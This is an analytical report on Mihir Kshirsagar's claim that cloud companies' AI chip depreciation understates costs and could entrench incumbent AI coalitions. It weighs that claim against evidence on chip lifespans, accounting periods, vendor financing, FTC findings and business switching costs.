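# Mihir Kshirsagar on market concentration and antitrust in generative AI

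## Kshirsagar's argument and the views it competes with

Mihir Kshirsagar is a lawyer who directs the technology policy clinic at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. In late 2025 he argued that the largest cloud computing companies spread the cost of their AI chips over more years than the chips will be worth running, which makes the companies look more profitable than they are. In his account, this lets them, and the AI developers allied with them, sell generative AI services cheaply while businesses are choosing their suppliers. By the time the full cost shows in the accounts, those businesses may have built so much around one supplier that they will not leave, even for a better and cheaper rival.

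Antitrust law, which most other countries call competition law, limits how powerful companies may treat their rivals and which mergers they may carry out. Authorities began examining generative AI early. Korinek and Vipra (2024) report in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers in January 2024, and that American, British and European Union authorities issued a joint statement about control of the industry's inputs that July. Kshirsagar thought that such inquiries kept to traditional antitrust subjects, such as market share and exclusionary conduct, and that hardly anyone had examined the companies' accounts.

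### The author and his texts

Kshirsagar came to the subject from litigation. After earning a law degree from the University of Pennsylvania in 2006, he worked on antitrust, securities and commercial disputes at two New York firms, Cravath, Swaine & Moore and Cahill Gordon & Reindel. He then served as lead trial counsel in the New York Attorney General's internet and technology bureau, where he won one of the largest consumer payouts in the state's history, according to Princeton CITP's profile, *Mihir Kshirsagar*. His evidence on chips and accounts comes from engineers, analysts and company filings rather than his own measurements.

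The argument appears in four texts, all from the last three months of 2025. Kshirsagar gave the short version in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, an October 2025 blog post. He had begun looking at what AI services cost to supply after news of a deal between OpenAI and the chip maker AMD, and a conversation with his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan. He wrote that he was "open to being wrong" and asked for corrections. The long version is *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, a forty-page draft by Kshirsagar and Chen (2025), dated 12 October 2025. In the post, Kshirsagar says that nobody yet knows whether customers will be stuck, while in the draft he and his colleague Felix Chen judge it the most likely outcome.

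The Digital Competition Conference, which met in Washington in February 2026, accepted the draft for publication. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's programme, *Digital Competition Conference 2026* (2026), lists it among additional papers rather than those that speakers presented. The programme also lists Kshirsagar's centre as one of three co-hosts, so the acceptance was not fully independent.

Kshirsagar extends the argument in two later posts. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, he compares the AI boom with those in railways, electricity and telecoms. In *AI Chip Lifespans*, published on 18 December 2025, he responds to the chip maker Nvidia, whose spokesperson had pointed to a second-hand market for older chips. By then the accounting had become a public dispute, and a news report carried by SpaceDaily had quoted Kshirsagar alongside the investor Michael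 Burry, who called the practice "fraud". Kshirsagar and Chen do not allege fraud. They accept that companies may sincerely expect revenue to catch up with costs, but they are concerned about what happens to competition in the meantime.

### The terms of the argument

People who study the industry use the term *AI stack* for the layers of business between a silicon chip and a finished AI service. Kshirsagar and Chen use three layers: infrastructure (chips and the cloud companies that rent them out), models (trained systems such as OpenAI's GPT series) and applications (where businesses choose models and build them into their operations). An insurer that sorts its claims with an OpenAI model in Microsoft's data centres is in the application layer, and relies on Microsoft for infrastructure and OpenAI for the model.

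*Foreclosure* means cutting rivals off from customers or inputs they need to compete. For example, a cloud company would foreclose a competing AI developer by refusing to rent it chips.

*Switching costs* are the money, work and disruption involved in changing supplier. The insurer would have to rewrite its instructions for a new model, test that model on old claims, renew its security approvals and retrain its staff. If these burdens outweigh the benefit of the better offer, the insurer stays with its current supplier, which economists call lock-in.

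*Depreciation* means spreading the cost of an asset over several years of accounts. A delivery firm that pays $60,000 for a van and expects to drive it for six years reports a cost of $10,000 a year, although it paid the full price on the first day. If the van lasts only three years, the true cost is $20,000 a year, and the firm has been overstating its annual profit by $10,000. Kshirsagar and Chen think the cloud companies are overstating their profits in the same way. The companies write off chips over five to six years, but Kshirsagar and Chen estimate that the chips are worth running for only one to three. They use the term *capital subsidy* for the gap between reported depreciation and what they consider the true yearly cost, though no government pays it.

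### Where market power will settle

Kshirsagar and Chen expect models to become interchangeable, so they do not expect the best one to win the market. In their judgement, the gains from ever larger training runs are fading, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are catching up with the models that companies keep to themselves. Once any of several models can do the job, no developer can charge much for quality, and customers stay because of what they have built around the model, such as software connections, compliance work, staff habits and multi-year contracts.

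This is why Kshirsagar and Chen emphasize timing. They treat the first three years as a formation window, in which alliances such as Microsoft and OpenAI's can price low and still report healthy results. In the fourth and fifth years, they argue, the cost of replacing chips shows up in the accounts, but by then customers have already settled on a provider. This is an unusual theory of foreclosure, since in the textbook case a company denies its rivals something they need. Here the rivals can buy chips and approach customers freely, but they must bid against firms whose accounts, in Kshirsagar and Chen's view, systematically understate their costs.

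The later post on historical patterns gives a reason why holding these customers would be profitable. Nineteenth-century railways came under the control of a few owners, but much of the benefit went to others. A railway charged an Iowa farmer by weight and distance, could not easily see which crops were most profitable, and did not go into farming. Regulators also eventually held down its rates. A cloud company allied with an AI developer charges by use with no such limit on its rates, may be able to learn from its traffic which customers' products are succeeding, and often sells competing products. Kshirsagar describes the customers as "renting cognition". So although he and Chen locate the contest at the application layer, the gains in his account go largely to infrastructure owners.

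The premise that models are substitutes for one another has held up better than the premise that their progress has plateaued. Models kept improving. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, described one laboratory's model leapfrogging another's every week, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). But models that improve at a similar pace remain substitutes, so most of Kshirsagar and Chen's argument holds without the plateau, provided that no developer pulls far ahead and stays there.

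Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Jai Vipra, a technology policy researcher, think a developer might do that. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) found that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several can. (Foundation models are large AI models that users can adapt to many tasks.) This is because a developer spends an enormous sum on training before its first sale, a smaller sum on adapting the model to each use, and very little on each answer the model gives. The more answers it sells, the less each one costs on average, so a large developer can undercut a small one.

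The upfront cost has also been growing. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for leading models rose about threefold a year. If customers' spending can support six leading models this year, and that spending doubles by next year while the cost of a model triples, it can then support only four. Data is a further barrier because late entrants can get less of it. Korinek and Vipra report that 79% of US news sites block the program OpenAI uses to collect text from the web, while Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms.

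Outsiders know only roughly how large the barrier is in dollars. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of an earlier version of the work, puts the cost of training Google's Gemini at $650 million. The 2024 revision puts the cost of the computing behind Gemini Ultra at $130 million. Both attribute their figures to the research group Epoch.

When Korinek and Vipra first wrote, in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had models that outranked the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users compare two answers and vote for the better one. The scores of the two top models implied that the first would beat the second only about 55% of the time. These developments complicated the thesis, and Korinek and Vipra accordingly described "fierce competition" in the present and treated monopoly as a future possibility. They wrote of "a growing force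 towards natural monopoly", which growth in the market might offset. The abstract of the journal version, Korinek and Vipra (2025), *Concentrating intelligence*, retains both the claim about present competition and the one about possible monopoly.

Korinek and Vipra see two routes from rivalry to concentration. The first is that the market could tip, as markets for online platforms did in the 2000s, when years of losses drove out most entrants and left one or a few companies to collect the profits. Some of the forces behind that tipping are weaker in generative AI, since one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT. A newer force might replace them, because a laboratory with a better model can use it to build the next one faster and widen its lead. The second route is vertical integration, in which a company at one layer of the stack buys, funds or binds by contract a company at another.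 They acknowledge that this can also lower prices, because an integrated company need not add a profit margin at every stage.

Korinek and Vipra note that many observers thought the leading laboratories' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. A capital subsidy would produce low prices, but so would competition between close rivals. Korinek and Vipra add that it is hard to tell whether a young industry with high fixed costs and uncertain demand is selling below cost. Low prices alone are therefore not enough to establish Kshirsagar's argument about accounting.

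The Brookings Institution, which published the 2023 paper, discloses that it receives support from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon. Vipra and Korinek state that they took no money for the article from any company with an interest in it. Vipra held a fellowship from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and Korinek acknowledges a grant from the Institute for New Economic Thinking for the 2024 revision.

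The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman focus less on models than on the hardware and cloud computing that support them. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they find concentration "at and across a number of layers". Sitaraman describes four of these layers in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*. In hardware, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print advanced chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC dominates manufacturing, and Nvidia dominates design. Amazon, Microsoft and Google form an oligopoly in cloud computing. The model layer is more competitive, and the application layer is competitive for now.

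Sitaraman warns that a cloud company with its own models and applications could use its leverage to favour them over those of rivals who rent its machines. He and Narechania want to draw on the American law of networks, platforms and utilities, which long governed businesses such as railways and telephone companies. That law would let policymakers keep the layers under separate ownership, require access to infrastructure on equal terms, and make products from different suppliers work together. They also favour publicly owned cloud computing. His reasons go beyond prices to national security, since a war or a storm in Taiwan could halt the supply of chips, and to the political influence of very large firms.

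Sitaraman's finding that applications are competitive conflicts less with Kshirsagar and Chen's argument than it seems to, because they use the word "applications" differently. Sitaraman uses it for products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and counts the companies that offer them. Kshirsagar and Chen use it for businesses' decisions about which model to build on, and ask how easily a business could reverse its decision. Customers can find it hard to switch even in a market with many sellers.

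Later measurements support part of the law professors' account. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, scores each layer on a single index of concentration. Its figures match the scale that US merger reviewers use, which adds up the squares of all market shares, so a lone supplier scores 10,000. The use of models scores about 1,150, cloud computing 1,410, memory chips 4,174, chip packaging 8,100 and lithography 10,000. The hardware scores support Sitaraman's view more strongly than the cloud score does, since the 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated only above 1,800. None of these scores measures switching costs, which are Kshirsagar's main concern.

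### The case against intervening

Other writers think the market is working well. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy*, objects that authorities in the United States, the European Union and Britain have opened investigations into a young and fast-growing market before anyone can identify significant harm to competition. His title alludes to the story in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. In comments to the US Justice Department on competition in AI, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which describes itself as a nonprofit and nonpartisan research centre, argued that competition law should rest on clear rules, established precedent and evidence. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association funded by members including Amazon, Google and Meta, argues that competition in AI is healthy.

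Baasch brought the same view into government. He said that concentration "does not seem to be a problem here right now" and counted at least five laboratories at the frontier.

That count is good evidence against the claim that one company already owns the market for models. It is weaker evidence against Kshirsagar and Chen, who agree that models compete and see the problem elsewhere. The sceptics' better objection to them is that a forecast of lock-in is not yet a harm that anyone has suffered. Kshirsagar and Chen reply that an authority that waits for the harm will act only after customers are locked in, and they cite the long effort to loosen Google's hold on internet search. Korinek and Vipra see merit in both positions. They report the criticism that authorities acted too late against the online platforms, but they also warn against "fighting the previous war".

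Much of this disagreement is about how long to wait, which facts alone will not settle. But Kshirsagar's own argument depends on two questions that evidence can help answer. The first is whether the accounting gives the cloud companies an advantage over their rivals. The chips may last longer than he thinks, or investors may already see through the reported profits, and in either case slow depreciation would give no such advantage. The second is whether customers can leave. If a business can move to a different model with modest effort, shareholders would lose money on several years of underpriced AI, while everyone else would benefit from the low prices.

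## How long AI chips last and whether the accounting helps incumbents

Kshirsagar and Chen argue that an AI chip is worth running for only one to three years because heavy use wears it out and much faster chips soon replace it. They have little evidence for the claim about wear. The claim about replacement is stronger, but it suggests that chips lose value gradually rather than all at once.

### How long a chip is worth running

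The estimate of how long the chips physically last comes from one unnamed Google architect. According to Kshirsagar, the architect thought graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, last one to two years when they are busy 60% to 70% of the time. The architect expected heat and electrical stress to make them fail within three years at most.

Operators' records suggest much longer lives. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli 2026) cites the Delta supercomputer at NCSA, a computing centre in Illinois, where staff replaced only six chips among 448 Nvidia A100s over 895 days and 608 newer H100s over 146 days. The annual replacement rate was 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s, although the H100 rate is based on just two replacements. A higher figure, 9% a year, comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, which faulty chips and memory interrupted 220 times in 54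 days on 16,384 H100s. But Meta was counting interruptions, and a restart fixes most memory errors. Even if each interruption had destroyed a chip, about three-quarters of the chips would have survived three years at that rate.

The release of faster chips is a better reason to expect AI chips to have short lives. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, introduced in 2024, runs models four to five times as fast as the H100, which came out two years earlier. In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen estimate that a three-year-old H100 costs about five times as much to use per token, the fragment of text developers use to measure and price a model's output.

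Cloud companies have nevertheless kept old chips in service. Zeoli notes that Google withdrew its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and that Microsoft retired the V100 eight years after its launch. Chips bought late served for less time. Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year, so the H100 may become outdated faster than its predecessors did.

Nvidia argues in its defence that old chips move on to easier work. A chip might be used first to train a leading model, then for inference (running finished models for users), and finally for general scientific computing. In a Princeton CITP post, Kshirsagar accepts that this could justify depreciation over five or six years, and he sets three tests for it.

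Kshirsagar first questions whether there are enough buyers for used chips. Nvidia's data-centre sales exceed $115 billion a year, and he thinks the used market is a fraction of that size, though he gives no figure for it. Most businesses rent their computing and lack the power, cooling and networking to run used chips themselves, and the firms that do have these facilities are largely the ones trying to sell.

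New chips would also have to arrive slowly enough for buyers to absorb the old ones. Kshirsagar compares this with Tesla, whose price cuts on new cars lowered the value of used ones by 25% to 30% a year. Electricity makes the problem worse for chips, because a data centre with a fixed power supply can earn more by using that power for a newer chip. Its owner may therefore scrap an H100 that still works.

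Kshirsagar's last test is whether rents for old chips hold up. He reports that the price of renting an H100 fell from more than $8 an hour to about $2.50. On 17 December 2025 the data firm Silicon Data put the H100 at $2.10 an hour and the older A100 at $1.35. He concludes that rents barely cover running costs, but he does not say what those costs are.

Suppose an H100 cost $30,000, the price Kshirsagar uses elsewhere, and customers rented it 60% of the time at $2.10 an hour. It would bring in about $11,000 a year, so its owner would take almost three years to recover the price, even before electricity and staff costs. That is a poor return on a new chip, but an owner who has already bought one still has reason to keep it running. Customers were also still paying for the A100 more than five years after its 2020 launch. Kshirsagar expected H100s to become uneconomic once Blackwell chips were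 plentiful, but that prediction can't be tested with prices from a single day in December 2025.

Zeoli's view fits this evidence best. He thinks chips last long enough to justify six years of depreciation but earn most of their money early, whereas the companies depreciate them by the same amount every year. If he is right, reported costs are too low in a chip's first years, as Kshirsagar and Chen argue, even though they underestimate how long the chip lasts.

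### The periods companies use

Kshirsagar and Chen's list of the companies' depreciation periods needs correcting. Microsoft (2026) gives a range of two to six years for servers and network equipment in its accounts for the year to June 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent, generally uses six years, and Meta moved to 5.5 years at the start of 2025. Amazon (2026) uses six years for some servers and five for others.

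| Company | Kshirsagar and Chen's figure | Period in the company's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 4–6 years | 2–6 years |
| Amazon | 5 years | 5–6 years |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4 years | 6 years |
| Meta | 5 years | 5.5 years |

Most of these corrections help Kshirsagar and Chen, because the four-year figure for Google did not fit their claim that companies use five to six years.

They are wrong, however, that companies left their accounting unchanged as AI spending grew. Microsoft raised its estimate of how long its servers last from four years to six in July 2022, according to Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*. Amazon raised its own estimate in 2022 and again in 2024, and the second change cut that year's depreciation by $3.2 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*.

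Companies have a lot of room for judgement in estimating how long their equipment will last. In January 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate for some equipment from six years to five because of the pace of AI development. The change added $1.4 billion to its depreciation for the year. Meta lengthened its estimate that same month and expected to report about $2.9 billion less depreciation.

### The capital subsidy year by year

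To show how large the capital subsidy might be, Kshirsagar takes Microsoft's AI spending of about $80 billion a year and assumes that half goes on computing hardware. That $40 billion costs $13.3 billion a year if spread over three years, but $6.7 billion a year if spread over six. If the chips last three years and Microsoft spreads their cost over six, its reported profit is $6.7 billion too high in the first year.

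That sum covers only one year's purchases. Microsoft buys chips every year, and each batch adds to the gap for three years, then reduces it for the next three because Microsoft is still recording depreciation on chips it no longer uses. If hardware spending stayed at $40 billion a year, the figures would be as follows.

| Year | Cost over a three-year life ($bn) | Reported over six years ($bn) | Gap ($bn) |
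|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0 |

So the subsidy grows larger than Kshirsagar and Chen calculate, and then disappears. They put it at $25 billion a year for the whole industry, or $75 billion over three years. But their assumptions give $150 billion over the same period once each year's new purchases are included. Rajgopal's *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026) reports a similar estimate from Michael Burry, who expects the largest companies to understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. The timing also fits Kshirsagar and Chen's theory, since the subsidy peaks in the third year, at the end of their formation window.

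The gap closes only if spending stops growing. If hardware purchases grew by 20% a year, the gap would settle at about 18% of each year's purchases, and if they grew by 50%, at about a quarter. Microsoft's spending on property and equipment grew even faster over the two years after June 2024, from $44.5 billion in the year to that month to $64.6 billion and then $115.9 billion. Amazon expected to invest about $200 billion in 2026. Applying Kshirsagar's assumptions to Microsoft's last three years of purchases gives a gap of about $19 billion in the latest year, or 12% of operating profit. That is probably an overestimate, because it ignores the older servers that Microsoft was still depreciating.

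Depreciation at Amazon's cloud business has already risen from 11% of sales in early 2024 to 19% in early 2026, according to figures Hudson Labs collected. The business's operating margin stayed at about 38%, so Amazon has absorbed the increase so far.

### The $1.5 trillion revenue gap

Kshirsagar and Chen also use short chip lives to argue that the whole industry is harder to sustain than it looks. The consultancy Bain had estimated that by 2030 revenue would fall $800 billion a year short of the amount needed to fund AI infrastructure. Kshirsagar and Chen raise the shortfall to more than $1.5 trillion, but their calculation does not support the increase.

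The original calculation, in Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), does not include depreciation. Bain expected the necessary data centres to cost $500 billion a year. Based on the ratio of investment to revenue that cloud companies can sustain, it calculated that they would need $2 trillion in annual revenue to pay for this. Businesses could supply $1.2 trillion by moving all their in-house computing budgets to the cloud and reinvesting what AI saved them, which would leave a shortfall of $800 billion.

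Kshirsagar and Chen attribute different inputs to Bain, with investment of $250 billion to $300 billion a year and a required return of 15% to 20%. They add $40 billion to $50 billion for faster replacement and then appear to divide the total by the rate of return. For example, $350 billion divided by 15% gives $2.33 trillion, the top of their range for the revenue required. But a 15% return on $350 billion is a profit of $52.5 billion a year. Dividing $350 billion by 15% gives the capital a company would have to invest to earn a profit of $350 billion a year, not the revenue it needs.

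The same method produces a gap above $800 billion before any adjustment for chip life. Dividing $250 billion by 20% gives $1.25 trillion of required revenue. Kshirsagar and Chen expect AI to earn at most $300 billion, which leaves a gap of at least $950 billion.

A correction that kept Bain's method would be much smaller. If half of the $500 billion goes on hardware, a three-year life instead of six adds about $42 billion a year in depreciation. At Bain's ratio of four dollars of revenue to one of investment, covering that would take another $167 billion of revenue, bringing the gap to a little under $1 trillion. Kshirsagar's argument about competition requires only that costs look low while customers are choosing, so it does not depend on the larger number.

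### Whether investors can see the cost

Changing a depreciation period does not change a company's cash flow. The company pays for its chips when it buys them, so investors who watch its cash can see the cost without waiting for depreciation. Microsoft's cash flow statement for the year to June 2026 adds $38.5 billion of depreciation and similar charges back to profit, and lists the $115.9 billion of purchases separately. Amazon's results for the second quarter of 2026 beat market expectations. But Chang (2026) reports in *AI's payback math* that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was negative over the previous 12 months for the first time since 2023.

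Kshirsagar and Chen report that Barclays cut its earnings forecasts for companies investing heavily in AI by up to 10% to allow for shorter chip lives. They cite this to support their estimate, but it also means that some investors had stopped relying on the companies' figures.

Kshirsagar and Chen's answer draws on research into how accounting rules change business decisions. They argue that a company that reports higher profits can raise money on better terms, and can then afford to expand faster and charge less. In their account, Microsoft passes some of the benefit to OpenAI as cheap computing. Higher reported profits could have these effects if enough investors take them at face value. But Kshirsagar and Chen do not measure any effect on what these companies pay for capital, or explain why only the largest companies would benefit. Any company that owns chips has to estimate how long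 they will last, so a smaller cloud company could choose six years too.

Cash is a simpler explanation of the incumbents' advantage. Microsoft's operations generated $182.9 billion in cash in the year to June 2026, far more than it spent on property and equipment, so it could afford to underprice AI regardless of the depreciation period it used. Kshirsagar himself expects the companies that survive a bust to be those with large and continuous cash flow. Reported profit may matter more to Amazon, which will depend more on outside money if its free cash flow stays negative.

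Accounting specialists disagree about whether the depreciation periods are too long. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that they are unreasonable. He is more concerned that US rules do not require companies to depreciate the parts of an asset separately, and that a company that changes its estimate of an asset's life adjusts only future years. If a company buys $6 billion of chips, charges $1 billion in each of the first two years, and then cuts their expected life from six years to three, it has to charge the remaining $4 billion in the third year. A late correction would therefore reduce profits suddenly, much as Kshirsagar and Chen predict.

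Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that better software keeps old hardware productive. Rajgopal thinks an old chip that still works doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment paid off, and he wants investors to have enough information to check both.

### Vendor financing and the telecom bust

Vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to its customers or invests in them, can make demand look stronger than it is. Kshirsagar and Chen's main example is a circular set of deals. Nvidia invested in OpenAI, which signed $22.4 billion of contracts with the cloud company CoreWeave. CoreWeave had bought about $7.5 billion of chips from Nvidia, which owned about 7% of CoreWeave. Kshirsagar and Chen do not suggest that any of these deals was improper, but outsiders cannot easily tell how many chips CoreWeave would have bought without Nvidia's support. CoreWeave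 probably did not depend on Nvidia for most of the money, because Nvidia's stake was worth about $3 billion in June 2025, well below what CoreWeave had spent on chips.

Their precedent is the telecom boom of the late 1990s. The equipment maker Lucent committed $8.1 billion, or 24% of its annual revenue, to financing its customers. Forty-seven of the newer local telephone companies went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003, and Lucent wrote off $3.5 billion in loans. Kshirsagar and Chen count about $110 billion in investments and commitments by Nvidia, or 67% of its revenue. But $100 billion of that was a single commitment to OpenAI, announced only weeks earlier. Without it, the share falls to about 6%.

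Cloud companies finance their customers too. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI and recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from it in the year to June 2026. Microsoft had invested a total of $11.9 billion in OpenAI by then, so at least half of that revenue must have come from OpenAI's customers or other backers. Amazon's stake in Anthropic has a more visible effect on Amazon's profit. In 2025 Amazon recorded $13.3 billion of gains, mainly from that stake, which was more than nine times the depreciation it added by shortening the useful lives it assumes for its servers.

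Kshirsagar's larger concern is that an AI bust would leave newcomers no cheap way into the market. When telecom companies failed, others cheaply bought their fibre-optic cable, which worked for decades. Railway track from the 1880s was still useful in the 1920s. But if AI went bust in 2027, he writes, two-year-old H100s would be "comparatively worthless", because the surviving companies would be running much better chips.

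The contrast is less sharp than he makes it. He and Chen say in the draft that cheap fibre helped new entrants compete, but Kshirsagar notes in his later post on historical booms that a handful of large carriers controlled broadband by the mid-2000s. The cables' long life helped the businesses that used them more than it helped competition between the companies that owned them.

An AI bust would also leave some lasting assets. Kshirsagar and Chen cite a McKinsey estimate that 25% of spending on AI infrastructure goes to power and cooling and 15% to construction. Microsoft now expects its data centres and offices to last 25 years rather than 15, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. A newcomer could buy a bankrupt company's data centre, with its power connection, and fill it with new chips.

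Short chip lives would also force the incumbents to keep buying new chips, which would limit the advantage of building first. Kshirsagar and Chen accept that newcomers might have better technology and lower costs, but expect them to fail anyway because of customers' switching costs.

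## Cloud partnerships and whether business customers can switch

Kshirsagar and Chen expect businesses to stay with their first AI supplier even when a better one appears. But so far, most large companies have bought from several developers at once. There is less evidence on whether companies can move work that already runs on one model. The partnerships have changed since 2025, and a business can now often switch models without leaving its cloud provider.

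### The coalitions in 2025

Kshirsagar divided the industry into three rival "incumbent coalitions". Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and sold its models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Amazon had backed Anthropic and sold its Claude models through Bedrock, a service where Amazon's cloud customers choose among AI models. Google owned a cloud business and the developer of the Gemini models, which it also built into Workspace, its office software. Kshirsagar and Chen set Meta apart because, although it had its own data centres and models, it used AI mainly to improve its advertising and social networks.

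Kshirsagar thought that independent developers increasingly needed to join a coalition to survive. He noted that Mistral had partnered with Microsoft and Cohere with Oracle.

Parts of this account were already out of date. Kshirsagar put Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $4 billion, but it had reached $8 billion by November 2024. He and Chen described Microsoft as OpenAI's exclusive source of computing, although the companies had dropped the exclusivity clause in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Kshirsagar also listed a $2 billion investment by Google in Anthropic, which meant that two competing cloud providers had invested in the company.

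### From low reported costs to locked-in customers

In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen trace the advantage from the cloud company's accounts to its customers in five steps.

1. Slow depreciation makes the cloud company look more profitable, so it can raise money more cheaply.
2. It rents computing to its partner below the market price, and puts the partner first when chips are scarce.
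3. The partner sells its models at prices that a developer paying full price for computing could not match.
4. Businesses spend months building around those models and sign contracts lasting several years.
5. The cloud company profits as these businesses store more data with it and buy its databases and security products.

Kshirsagar and Chen support the depreciation figures with company filings and analysts' forecasts, but they infer the later steps of their argument. They cite older research on lock-in in business software, but no contract, price list or customer record that shows those steps happening in AI. The missing evidence matters most for the cheap computing, because the accounting could affect customers only through it. The capital subsidy might have let Microsoft give OpenAI a discount without reporting a loss, but they do not show that it did.

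Better evidence comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google to hand over internal documents. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report published nine months before Kshirsagar and Chen's draft, confirms that partners received discounts, some significantly larger than certain advertised ones. But advertised discounts vary widely. Google offered about 56% off some AI computing for a three-year commitment, while an industry guide described 6% as reasonable for a customer spending $1 million a year with Amazon. The staff did not collect the discounts other large customers had negotiated privately, so they could not tell whether partners got a better deal than those customers.

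A discount would not prove that depreciation was the cause, either. Asoni, Farronato and colleagues point out in *Contested Ground* (2025) that a developer that buys computing at cost from a partner can afford more of it than one that raises the same money from investors and pays market rates. Three of the four authors work at the consultancy Charles River Associates and had advised technology firms on antitrust in AI, including Microsoft on investigations into its partnership with OpenAI. Their point is still sound, because a supplier can give up its profit margin for a partner whatever depreciation its accounts show.

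The FTC staff also found that the partnerships required developers to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud, which gave investors a motive unrelated to depreciation. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. One cloud company listed this guaranteed spending first among its reasons for its partnership, and another noted that it could resell or use the equipment if its partner ran out of money.

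The documents give Kshirsagar and Chen some support on priority access to chips. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. The staff warned that a cloud company might have reason to favour its partner over other developers, but did not find that any had. They also warned about switching costs for a developer such as Anthropic if it changed cloud companies, but did not study whether a business could change models. They reached no view on whether the partnerships harmed competition or broke the law.

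### Data and distribution

Korinek and Vipra see data as a barrier because new developers cannot get enough of it to train on. Kshirsagar and Chen are concerned with the customer's own data. A business that leaves Azure has to move or reconnect the data it keeps there, including its records and the examples it has used to adapt a model.

The coalitions also have an advantage in distribution. A bank that already uses Azure can add an OpenAI model under its existing contract and security arrangements, and Google can offer Gemini to everyone who uses Workspace. A new developer would need the bank to approve it as a supplier. According to the FTC staff, at least one partnership also effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own before launching it on its partner's cloud.

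But Amazon's Bedrock and its equivalents at Microsoft and Google also sell models from many developers. A business can use them to try a rival model without moving its data or security settings. It may then be free to change models but find it hard to change cloud providers. Kshirsagar and Chen mostly treat switching models and switching clouds as one problem, because in 2025 each leading developer seemed tied to a particular cloud company.

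### Three scenarios

Kshirsagar and Chen set out three ways the market could develop.

- **Models keep improving with more computing.** Customers choose the best model, and the coalitions that built the largest training facilities keep their lead.
- **Models plateau and customers are locked in.** Many developers offer models that are good enough, but businesses stay with their first supplier because moving costs more than it saves.
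- **Models plateau and switching is easy.** Businesses move to cheaper suppliers, and the coalitions have wasted money without shutting anyone out.

They dismiss continued improvement as increasingly implausible, citing a November 2024 essay on whether AI had hit a wall. Of the other two, they consider lock-in more likely because integrations are deep, long contracts carry penalties, and large suppliers have little reason to make leaving easy. They also argue that better technology would strengthen the incumbents, which can install faster chips and pass the improvement on to existing customers.

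Their evidence for expecting lock-in rather than easy switching is weak. They give no source for their claim that contracts with heavy penalties are common. They also say that no meaningful standards are emerging, even though they note that many suppliers already accept requests in OpenAI's format. This shared format means a business that switches has less code to rewrite, but it still has to test the new model and get it approved. They also put the burden of proof on anyone who expects switching costs to stay low, which may be a reasonable rule for a cautious regulator but is not evidence that those costs are high.

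### The comparison with Google search

Kshirsagar's main precedent is Google, which paid billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine on Apple's Safari browser, Android phones and elsewhere. Users could choose another search engine in a few clicks but rarely did, and in 2024 a US federal court found the arrangements anticompetitive. He reasons from this that AI suppliers should find it much easier to keep business customers, who would need months of work to switch.

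This comparison overlooks a difference in kind between the two cases. Most people stayed with Google because they never considered leaving, not because leaving was expensive, and switching would have saved them no money. A large company has staff whose job is to compare suppliers, and it has much more to gain from switching. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) found that large companies spent an average of about $7 million a year on language models. Saving a fifth of that would free $1.4 million a year, which could pay for a good deal of migration work.

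Asoni and colleagues also note that AI developers charge for their models, so a newcomer can charge less, whereas a rival search engine could not undercut Google because search was free to users. They think AI developers gain less from each additional user than search engines did, but warn that this could change as applications draw on more of their customers' own data.

Defaults do matter in business software. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 65% of companies preferred products from established suppliers when available, citing trust, easier purchasing and a better fit with existing systems. Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into its office programs, was the most widely used chat product. The search case therefore applies better to assistants bundled with software a company already has than to models its engineers select and test.

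### Models kept improving

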